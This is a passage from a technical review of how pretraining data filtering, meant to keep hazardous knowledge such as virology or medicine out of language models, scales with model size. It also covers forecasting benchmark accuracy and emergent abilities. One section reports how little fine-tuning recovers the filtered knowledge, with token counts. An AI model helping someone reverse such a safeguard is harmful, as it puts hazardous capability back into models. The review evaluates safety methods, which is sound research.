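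A constant difference in loss can correspond to a growing slowdown, so the flat result under document filtering is consistent with the rising slowdown that Rathi and Radford found. Glarou and Jaggi don't calculate the slowdown, which would be needed to check whether it grew in their models. They report that document filtering added 0.23 to the loss on PubMed articles at the second-largest model size and 0.21 at the largest, a drop of about 9%.

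If both families follow power laws without a floor, the slowdown depends only on the ratio of their losses. The slowdown would then have stayed the same if the unfiltered model's loss also fell by 9%. Since compute rose about fourfold between the two sizes, that corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 0.07. The slowdown grew if the exponent was larger and shrank if it was smaller, but two rounded numbers aren't enough to tell which happened.

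### Other subjects, up to 5 billion parameters

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their general corpus combined FineWeb-Edu, code and scientific papers. They added four specialist collections, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together were 1% of the size of the general corpus. The unfiltered models trained on all of this data, while the filtered models trained on only the general corpus and the virology collection.

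At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest of these models took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, more than seven times as much as Rathi and Radford's largest. Frontier models such as Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra took roughly 170,000 to 330,000 times as much compute as this model, a gap of a little over five orders of magnitude, compared with six for Rathi and Radford's.

The gap on the three removed subjects widened as the models got larger, while the filtered models stayed close to the unfiltered ones on the general corpus and virology. Roland and colleagues measure the gap with a compute ratio, the fraction of training the unfiltered model had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a twofold slowdown.

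These slowdowns are not comparable with those of Rathi and Radford, who look for a match among smaller models that have finished training. A large model early in its training usually needs more compute to reach a given loss than a small model trained to completion, so the compute ratio should imply a smaller slowdown for the same filter.

Roland and colleagues suggest why the gap widened. Small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can learn from the general corpus. Larger models have already learned most of this, so more of their improvement on nuclear physics, for example, has to come from text about nuclear physics, which the filtered model never sees. This is speculation, but it would apply to any subject and is the best explanation so far for why filtering should become more effective with scale. If it is right, the effect could level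 off once nearly all of the improvement is specific to the subject.

The experiment removed specialist text more cleanly than a realistic filter would. The text came from separate collections that the researchers could leave out whole, so they did not need a classifier to find it among billions of web pages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how classifier errors affect the trend. Specialist text also made up the same share of the corpus at every model size. The researchers trained three models with different random seeds at each size below 2 billion parameters, but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion, so the trend is least certain at the sizes closest to the frontier.

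### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Fine-tuning is brief further training on chosen text. Someone who has a model's weights can use it to teach the model what the filter kept out, so the number of tokens this takes is another measure of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each filtered model on PubMed articles until its loss on other PubMed articles matched the unfiltered model's. They tried several learning rates for each model and kept the fastest.

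The document-filtered models caught up after 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning at the smallest size and 100,000 at the largest, or about three training steps. Pretraining data grew ninefold over the same range, so the fine-tuning needed fell more than tenfold as a share of pretraining. Token-filtered models needed more fine-tuning as they grew, from 160,000 tokens to 230,000, though the last figure again includes the effect of the stronger filter.

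Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a proportion of pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, their token-removal model needed almost nine times as many fine-tuning tokens as their document-filtered one. The ratio was about two in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models. The advantage of token filtering evidently depends on details of the filters and training, and perhaps on model size.

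Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model of 521 million parameters caught up on PubMed text after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens, but its added loss on medical questions was 1.54, slightly higher than before. The two smaller models didn't improve on the questions either. Fine-tuning probably taught all three the style and vocabulary of journal articles, which are rare on educational web pages, but few of the facts they needed for the answers. Slowdowns measured on PubMed articles may therefore overstate how much medical knowledge filtered models lack, because part of the loss difference could reflect unfamiliar style.

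Filtered models need far more training to recover when they can't close part of the gap by learning the style of the removed text. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology articles out of English Wikipedia and trained a model of 254 million parameters on the rest. It needed 85 million tokens of biology articles to match an unfiltered model on them, or 92 million when a stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model of 224 million parameters needed 120,000 tokens, about 700 times fewer. Biology articles look much like other Wikipedia articles, so Shilov and colleagues' model had already learned the style. Style may not explain the whole difference, because Shilov and colleagues also took much larger training steps and mixed in an equal amount of harmless text.

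Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in their main corpus so that specialist papers would differ from it in content but not format. They fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. Small filtered models recovered much of what they lacked, while larger ones recovered progressively less. Some decline was to be expected, because the same amount of fine-tuning is a smaller share of a larger model's training. Still, half a million tokens would have been more than enough for every document-filtered model in the PubMed test. Fine-tuning token counts are therefore useful for comparing model sizes within one study but not for comparing studies.

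Glarou and Jaggi's method slows recovery more than filtering alone does. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Models trained this way needed 390,000 tokens to catch up at the smallest size and 2.09 million at the largest, about 20 times as many as the document-filtered model of that size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of pretraining. The increase with size comes from these added steps, so it can't be used to project the effect of filtering alone.

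### Leakage in methods that keep the hazard text

Shilov and colleagues measured how leakage changes with model size. Their result is encouraging but easy to misapply to filtering, because their method trains on all of the text. It confines hazard knowledge to designated parameters and then erases those parameters. They trained models of 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the hazard domain, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled.

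The researchers measured leakage by working out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to train on to reach the same Spanish loss as the model with its designated parameters erased. One model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the erasure, its Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage was consistently higher in smaller models, and in the largest it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

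By the same definition, a filter's leakage is 100% at every size, because the model trains normally on every token that the filter misses. The method of Shilov and colleagues leaks so little because unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes the same parameters as labelled Spanish text, which the researchers erase. A filtered model has no such parameters to erase. The falling leakage is a reason to study this kind of method in larger models, but not a reason to be more confident in filters.

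Roland and colleagues directly compared filtering with a method that gives each specialist subject a small module, which the developer can later switch off. Their models had 800 million parameters. When half of the training data had no labels, the filter treated that half as harmless, so the filtered models trained on it. At this size, a filter that missed half of its target barely slowed learning of the removed subjects, with a compute ratio of 0.85, or a slowdown of about 1.2 times. With the modules, the ratio was 0.60, a slowdown of about 1.7 times.

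### What has to stay fixed from one size to the next

A trend across model sizes shows the effect of scale only if nothing else changes between the models. The classifier and its threshold should stay the same, so that the filter removes the same share of all text and misses the same share of hazard text at every size. The number of hazard tokens missed should be allowed to grow with the corpus, as it would in a real training run. Glarou and Jaggi strengthened their token filter at the largest size to keep general performance comparable. That is sensible when comparing methods at one size, but it mixes the effect of the filter with the effect of scale.

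What replaces the removed text also matters. When researchers remove documents and train for the same number of tokens, the filtered model sees more harmless text than the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models accordingly had a loss on general text 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the unfiltered models. Their token-filtered models had a loss 0.02 to 0.06 higher, because the blank markers that replaced the removed tokens took up space and gave the models nothing to learn. A large model may also run out of filtered text and have to repeat documents when the smaller models in its family did not. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a corpus large enough for the biggest model.

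The filter should also start at the same point in training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that masking was about ten times less effective when the first 40% of training was unfiltered. A developer who adds a filter partway through a frontier run therefore can't rely on a trend from models filtered from the beginning. The number of tokens per parameter also has to stay constant, as it did in all three families, at about 20.

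The choice of optimizer can also create a false trend. Rathi and Radford switched from the Muon optimizer to AdamW because Muon left their models undertrained as compute increased. If they had kept Muon, the larger unfiltered models would have learned less medicine than they should have, which could have hidden some of the growth in the gap. Glarou and Jaggi used Muon for their main models, after rescaling its updates to match the typical size of AdamW's. This difference in optimizers is another reason to be cautious about interpreting the difference between the two trends.

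Random variation would take the least compute to fix of these problems. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once. They averaged the fine-tuning results over three seeds, but those seeds changed only the order of the fine-tuning text. If chance differences between pretraining runs explain the scatter in their document-filter results, training four models of each kind at each size would narrow the uncertainty in the slope from about ±0.15 per doubling to about ±0.04. Most of the extra compute would go to the largest models, because the compute per run rises with the square of model size. Three extra runs at each of the three smaller sizes would together use slightly less compute than one extra run at 1,030 million parameters.

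## Why benchmark accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss

Small model families show the gap most clearly in loss, but anyone deciding whether a filtered frontier model is safe to release will probably want its score on a benchmark such as WMDP. Researchers have sometimes forecast benchmark scores to within a few percentage points, but only for models trained on the same data as the smaller models they extrapolated from, and with at most about 1,000 times more compute. Forecasting the accuracy gap requires predicting two scores, one for a model trained on filtered data and one for a model trained on unfiltered data, at about a million times the compute of the small models.

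### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve while loss falls smoothly, so researchers usually forecast accuracy from task loss, the model's loss on the correct answer. They fit task loss against model size and the amount of training data, then fit accuracy against task loss. In an early version published in 2024, Gadre and colleagues predicted average error over 17 benchmarks from loss on general web text. Meta used a similar method to forecast its Llama 3 model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

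Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, wanted forecasts for individual benchmarks. For the first step they used the common scaling law with separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

task loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

For the second they used an S-shaped curve, where L is task loss:

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k × (L − L₀))) + b

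Here b is the accuracy of random guessing, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. Since accuracy rises as loss falls, k is negative.

One study trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then used them to forecast the benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as training the largest small model. Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four of the eight, the error was under 2 points for both models.

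The errors behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. The table gives relative errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, so an error of 10% on a true score of 60% would be 6 percentage points. The middle column shows the S-shaped curve's error when its input is the model's actual task loss.

| Benchmark | Error in task loss | Error in accuracy, given the actual task loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
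|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Two moderate errors combined into a large one on ARC-Challenge, while two errors happened to cancel on BoolQ, a yes/no question set that Bhagia and colleagues left out of their main results because it was noisy. An accurate final prediction is therefore weak evidence that both steps were right, and a method that succeeds by luck at one scale may fail at the next.

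Bhagia and colleagues found that benchmarks whose task loss fluctuated more over the last ten saved checkpoints of a small model tended to have larger errors in the second step, with a correlation of 0.82. Benchmarks with few questions, such as OpenBookQA with 500, also gave inconsistent results. WMDP's chemistry part has only 408 questions.

Accuracy also depends on the format of the questions. Bhagia and colleagues scored each option by the probability the model gave to its full text. They found that models can't reliably answer by picking a letter from a list until they have several billion parameters. Most models in the paired families are smaller than that, so lettered options would test their skill with the format as well as their knowledge of the subject.

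On several benchmarks, using loss on general web text instead of task loss as the intermediate measure gave better forecasts, and the forecast error on ARC-Challenge fell from 16.9% to 1.4%. But forecasting a filter's effect requires an intermediate measure that the filter changes. Filtered and unfiltered models have nearly the same loss on general text, so a curve based on that loss would wrongly forecast nearly the same hazard score for both.

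### The effect of wrong options

Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer, but the model gets a multiple-choice question right only if that probability is higher than the probability of every alternative. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a major reason why accuracy is hard to predict. In the paper's example, a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if it divides the other 60% evenly among the wrong options, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them. Its task loss is the same in both cases.

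"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measures how closely the score on each question tracks training compute within a model family, at each stage of scoring. It covers five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when that probability was divided by the total for the available options, and fell further when answers were marked right or wrong. The Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, did little to restore the correlation because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

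Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't average out over a thousand questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer. The average probability on wrong options is therefore a poor predictor of how many questions a model will get right. They found that, for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

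They did not test filtered models, but their argument applies to those too. The wrong options in a virology question are usually also terms from virology, and a filter removes text about those as well. An unfiltered model might give the four options probabilities of 4%, 2%, 1% and 1%, with the correct answer first and the remainder going to text that isn't among the options. A filter that makes all four options ten times less likely raises task loss by 2.3, but the model still answers correctly. A filter that makes only the correct answer less likely, by a factor of three, raises task loss by just 1.1, but the model now gets the question wrong.

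In the first case, a curve fitted on unfiltered models would predict too low a score for the filtered model and overstate the accuracy gap. In the second case, it would understate the gap. It seems more likely to overstate the gap when the wrong options are technical terms that the filter also made unfamiliar, but which error is more likely probably varies by benchmark and filter.

Bhagia and colleagues tried replacing task loss with a measure that includes the wrong options, with mixed results. Their forecasts improved for both target models on three of the eight benchmarks, but on MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. A measure more closely related to accuracy can still be a poor choice if it is harder to extrapolate. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question,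 but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

### How the training corpus changes the link from loss to ability

A forecast for a filtered model also assumes that loss has the same meaning in both families. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested a closely related assumption with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's task loss against its loss on ordinary text and fitted a curve of the form

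task loss = K × (text loss − E_text)^κ + E_task

where E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on that corpus can reach on each kind of material. They then changed one part of the training setup at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve.

Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve. Switching from Llama to Mamba, which processes text very differently, also had little effect. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile corpus moved it slightly, and many filters change a corpus at least as much as that.

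Two of their Llama models, each with 417 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, had the same average loss of 3.58 on five collections of ordinary text. Their average task losses differed, at 4.04 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu and 4.78 for the one trained on C4, a general web corpus. Most of this difference comes from MMLU, where the result may be unstable, since a slightly smaller FineWeb-Edu model did much worse. Without MMLU, the averages are 4.49 and 4.65. The C4 model was better on two benchmarks of everyday common sense, and the FineWeb-Edu model was better on science questions. The models therefore knew different things despite their equal average loss, and filtering is meant to create such differences.

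Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answer, not accuracy. Their result is a strong reason not to forecast a filtered model's task loss from its loss on general text, but it doesn't show whether the training corpus also changes the S-shaped curve that links task loss to accuracy. There is reason to suspect it does, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to wrong options.

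More recent work supports the other half of the finding, that the link holds when the data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. When they plotted accuracy on several easy benchmarks against pretraining loss, both versions fell on the same curve. They conclude that small experiments can show which of two architectures is better, because the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach the corresponding accuracy. They exclude experiments that change the data, where neither pretraining loss nor benchmark trends reliably predict how larger models will perform. A paired comparison of filtered and unfiltered models changes the data, so their conclusion does not cover it.

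### Testing whether a filter moves the curve

Testing whether filtered models follow the unfiltered accuracy curve would take fairly little compute. Researchers would save checkpoints throughout a filtered and an unfiltered run and measure task loss and accuracy at each one. They would then fit the S-shaped curve to the unfiltered checkpoints and use it to predict the filtered model's accuracy from its task loss. If the filtered checkpoints were consistently above or below the curve, the filter would have changed the relationship between task loss and accuracy.

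Testing whether filtered and unfiltered models follow the same curve from loss to accuracy doesn't require a full family of models, because Bhagia and colleagues found that intermediate checkpoints and finished models tend to fall on the same curve. One pair with a few billion parameters might be enough, provided that both models score clearly above chance in the hazard domain or a proxy domain such as medicine. A second unfiltered run with a different random seed would help show how far a model can deviate from the curve without filtering. The retain domain provides another check, since both models should follow the same curve there.

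The benchmark also needs enough questions to distinguish a shift from chance variation. Recording the probability of every option would help explain any shift, and takes almost no extra work because the scoring software already calculates these probabilities.

Existing results don't settle whether filtering shifts the curve, because Glarou and Jaggi's models were too small for useful accuracy scores and Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance. More fundamentally, an effective filter keeps models off the part of the curve where a shift would be visible. Researchers could get around this by training models with several weaker filters and checking whether the shift grows with filter strength.

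### How often benchmark scores follow a simple trend

Even without a filter, many benchmarks don't improve smoothly with loss. In an earlier paper, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. The models differed in size and in training corpus. Lourie and colleagues called scaling predictable if the score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

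score = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x measures how well the model predicts held-out text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this description.

The other 28 tasks split into five groups. In the first, scores fell as loss improved, and in the second, they changed direction along the way. Scores in the third group improved, but noise made the trend hard to use. The fourth group had no visible trend. In the fifth, scores followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden rise that small models would not have revealed.

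The 39% figure measures how often one simple method works on one collection of tasks, so it doesn't show that 61% of benchmarks are unpredictable by any method. Lourie and colleagues judged the shape of each plot without giving a numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else might classify the borderline cases differently. They counted the S-shaped tasks as failures because those don't fit a straight line, but Bhagia and colleagues' method is designed for that shape and might handle some of them. Lourie and colleagues also used loss on general text, which for many benchmarks is a worse guide than task loss.

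Their comparisons between corpora are more relevant to filtering. The researchers took models trained on C4 and on another web corpus, RedPajama, and plotted the same benchmark scores against loss on C4 text and against loss on computer code. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, both sets of models followed the same trend when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss when it was measured on code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with loss measured on C4 text and worse with loss measured on code.

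A similar reversal could happen with filtered models. If a filtered and an unfiltered model are matched by loss on general text, the filtered one should score lower on hazard questions. If they are matched by loss on hazard text, the filtered model is usually much larger, and might score higher because it reasons better from what it does know. Researchers comparing two model families should therefore say which text they used to match the models, and ideally repeat the comparison with another text.

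Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one group's results and improved cleanly in the other's. Accuracy on BoolQ improved in one but showed no trend in the other, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. The groups had used different architectures, prompts and question formats, and sometimes a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues excluded another task, Social IQa, because one version of the software had wrong answers in its answer key. These problems matter less within a carefully matched pair of model families, but they make it risky to combine results from different filtering studies into one trend.

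### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

There is also good evidence that benchmark accuracy is more predictable than these results suggest. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip task loss and fit accuracy directly to compute. They first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1:

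Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

They then fit a power law to its negative logarithm:

−log Q = A / C^α

This formula gives an S-shaped curve with only two numbers to estimate for each benchmark, A and α. The team trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on a set of mathematics problems.

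In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in predicted loss carrying over into predicted accuracy. In one example, a two-step method matched the small models' results more closely than a direct one did but predicted the large models' results less accurately.

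Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about single-step forecasts, which in their tests were off by more than 30 points on average. Differences in method partly explain the disagreement. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated roughly 80-fold and 200-fold in compute, from much smaller models, while Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated less than sevenfold. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance, where noise affects the logarithm most. Direct fitting probably works well over a short distance once accuracy has begun to rise. The longest successful forecast they cite is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which predicted performance on programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The compute gap between the largest model in Rathi and Radford's family and frontier models is about a thousand times larger, or roughly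 a millionfold.

The direct method is difficult to apply to paired families. The 5-point rule would leave almost no data to fit in Rathi and Radford's filtered families. The formula also assumes that every model approaches a perfect score as compute increases, so using it for both families would force the accuracy gap to close eventually, whatever the data showed. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling, but small filtered models score too far below any ceiling for a researcher to estimate it. The two-step method is more flexible because it allows a filtered family to level off at a higher task loss and therefore at a lower score.

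Krajewski and colleagues caution that their results apply to a fixed data mixture and filtering pipeline, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained a second series of models on C4 alone, at 44 levels of compute up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight benchmarks still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. In effect, leaving out the two subjects prevented models from measurably learning them at up to 15 times the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model. This is mildly encouraging for filtering, but code and mathematics had made up a quarter of the original mixture, a far larger share than hazard text would, and the general web text had also changed.

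### Why the sign of the gap can remain uncertain

The accuracy gap is the difference between two forecasts, so its uncertainty depends on how far their errors move together. If the errors have standard deviations s_u for the unfiltered family and s_f for the filtered one, and the correlation between them is r, then

standard deviation of the gap's error = √(s_u² + s_f² − 2 × r × s_u × s_f)

Bhagia and colleagues achieved an average error of about 4 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 5 if the errors follow a bell curve. The table shows what this implies for a forecast gap of 10 points.

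| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation of the gap's error (points) | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | −4 to 24 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 to 20 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 6 to 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 9 to 11 |

If the errors are independent, the researcher can't tell which model will score higher. If they are almost perfectly correlated, the gap is much more certain than either score. A negative gap is implausible, so the researcher could reasonably rule it out in advance. That would leave a range from 0 to 24 points in the first row, which is still consistent with both a useless filter and a very effective one.

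On ARC-Challenge, Bhagia and colleagues underestimated the scores of their two target models by 16.9% and 17.5%. Both forecasts were poor, but the errors were so similar that they would have largely cancelled, making the forecast difference between the models fairly accurate. However, the two models shared a corpus and a fitted curve, so their errors had more in common than those of two separately fitted families would.

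Paired families share many sources of error. Both models answer the same questions, so mistakes in the answer key and an unusually easy selection of questions affect both. Errors from poor training settings can also cancel. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations they tried came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With just 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. If a filtered and an unfiltered model use the same imperfect settings, both losses will be too high by a similar amount, so the difference between them will be less affected, unless the filter changes which settings work best.

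An error that cancels in loss may still distort the accuracy gap, because the two models can be on different parts of the S-shaped curve. Take an invented benchmark on which

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6 / (1 + exp(4 × (L − 1)))

and suppose the forecast task losses are 0.4 for the unfiltered model and 1.0 for the filtered one. The predicted scores are 80% and 55%, a gap of 25 points. If both losses turn out to be 0.2 lower than forecast, the loss difference is still 0.6, but the scores are 83% and 66% and the gap is only 16 points. If both are 0.2 higher, the gap is 31 points. The filtered model is on the steep part of the curve, where a small change in loss has a large effect, while the unfiltered model is near the ceiling.

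Errors are least likely to cancel when they come from quantities that researchers estimate separately for each family, especially the loss floor. Lourie and colleagues fit the same scaling law to different samples of small models. The curves agreed closely near the data but diverged at larger scales because the estimated floors varied so much. Far enough beyond the data, the forecast gap between two families is mostly the difference between their estimated floors, both of which are very uncertain.

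Their comparison of two transformer architectures shows that assumptions about the loss floor can decide the sign of the predicted gap. Pre-norm transformers normalize the numbers entering each processing block, while post-norm transformers normalize them afterwards. Pre-norm models did better at every size tested. When the researchers fitted a separate loss floor for each architecture, the curves crossed and predicted that post-norm would do better at larger sizes. Pre-norm stayed ahead when they required both to have the same floor. Both approaches predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the data which was right.

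Filters let some of the targeted data through, which is the argument for fitting the filtered and unfiltered models with the same floor. If each model has its own floor, random error can create a permanent gap, or even a negative one. Researchers should report both fits and treat the gap as undecided wherever the fits disagree.

Forecasters can also make better use of the errors that cancel when one forecast is subtracted from the other. One way is to resample the questions and training runs in matched pairs, refit both the filtered and unfiltered families each time, and subtract the forecasts before calculating an interval. Another is to make the same forecast for a retain-domain benchmark, where the true gap should be close to zero. If the method forecasts a 6-point gap there, a 6-point forecast in the hazard domain is no evidence that the filter works.

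## Abilities that appear near a threshold

Forecasts of accuracy work best when small models already score somewhat above chance. On some benchmarks, models score at chance over a wide range of compute and improve quickly only after they pass a threshold. A filtered family learns the hazard domain more slowly, so it should pass the threshold at higher compute than an unfiltered one. The accuracy gap therefore depends on which families have passed the threshold.

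While both model families are below the threshold, both score at chance, so the gap is zero however good the filter is. Once the unfiltered family passes the threshold, the gap grows and can become very large. The filtered family still scores at chance, which shows that the filter has delayed the ability but not by how much. After the filtered family passes the threshold too, the gap narrows.

The slowdown determines the range of compute over which the gap persists. If the unfiltered family passes the threshold at 10²² FLOP, the filtered family passes it at 3 × 10²³ FLOP with a slowdown of 30, and at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a slowdown of 7,000. If the filtered family's loss floor is above the loss that the ability requires, it never passes the threshold, so the gap never closes.

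The S-shaped accuracy curves used earlier rise slightly even at very small scale, so a researcher could detect a small gap by adding more questions. Below a true threshold, extra questions don't help because there is no difference to detect. Researchers have long disputed whether real benchmarks have true thresholds.

### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and gives dozens of examples. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, models from three families scored no better than chance when trained with around 10²² FLOP, but far above it with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

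A chance-level score is weak evidence of how far a model is from gaining an ability. For example, Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute. Similarly, a filtered model that scores at chance on a hazard benchmark could be far from the threshold or just below it.

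Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that accuracy and exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that averaging easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold.

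Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models that scored near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't have long answers that a model could get partly right. They also could not tell from the improving loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

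*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looked for thresholds in pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and their checkpoints were tested on twelve benchmarks. Performance on eight benchmarks improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set, and mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The two exam sets still showed a turning point when scored with two smoother measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

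This result is compatible with the smoothly improving loss that Wei and colleagues found. Du and colleagues mark a random-guessing level for the probability of the correct option, which suggests that they divided it by the total probability of all the options. A model that has learned only how exam answers usually sound will assign more probability to every option, so its loss on the correct answer improves even though it is no better at choosing between the options. In a family of filtered models, task loss could therefore fall for some time before the models have learned anything useful about the hazard domain.

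Researchers now have good evidence that some jumps come from scoring and others do not. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found thresholds on MMLU and CommonsenseQA even with a smooth measure. Lourie and colleagues (2026) conclude from the literature that a careful choice of metric removes some irregular scaling but not all of it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is also about what a metric means, since a smoother number may not measure whether a model can do the task. Researchers still have no reliable way to tell from small models where a threshold will be.

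A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes another kind of discontinuity that smooth metrics do not remove. When researchers repeat a training run with different random seeds, the results can form two clusters, with some runs having the ability and others of the same size lacking it. A single pair of filtered and unfiltered models near a threshold could therefore show a large gap by chance. Training several seeds at each size would help detect this, but most of the paired families have only one.

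The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied to a family of filtered models. Du and colleagues claim that loss predicts ability only when the corpus, tokenizer and architecture stay fixed. They also measured loss on the whole corpus, and filtering barely changes that loss. A threshold in hazard-domain loss is more plausible, but none of these studies tested one.

### Medical exams at the edge of measurability

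A filter's effect on an ability is hard to measure below the threshold where the ability appears. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, only the 1.8-billion-parameter unfiltered model did well enough on exam questions for a filter's effect to be visible. The filtered models of that size scored near chance, so the results can't be used to estimate how much larger a filtered model would have to be to pass.

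Part of the difficulty was the question format, so Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and school science. Accuracy on similar held-out questions rose from 23% to 66%. Without this training, a low exam score could have meant either that a model knew no medicine or that it could not answer with a letter. They also tested the models without letters, by comparing the loss on each full answer, and the filtered models still scored around chance on medical questions.

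Their unfiltered model scored above chance on medical exams with about a twenty-fifth of the compute used by the models that Wei and colleagues report as scoring at chance on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the exams differ, but it suggests that a threshold can shift substantially. The educational corpus and the practice questions probably both helped. Wei and colleagues note that better training data may allow an ability to appear with less compute.

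### Fine-tuning to bring a threshold forward

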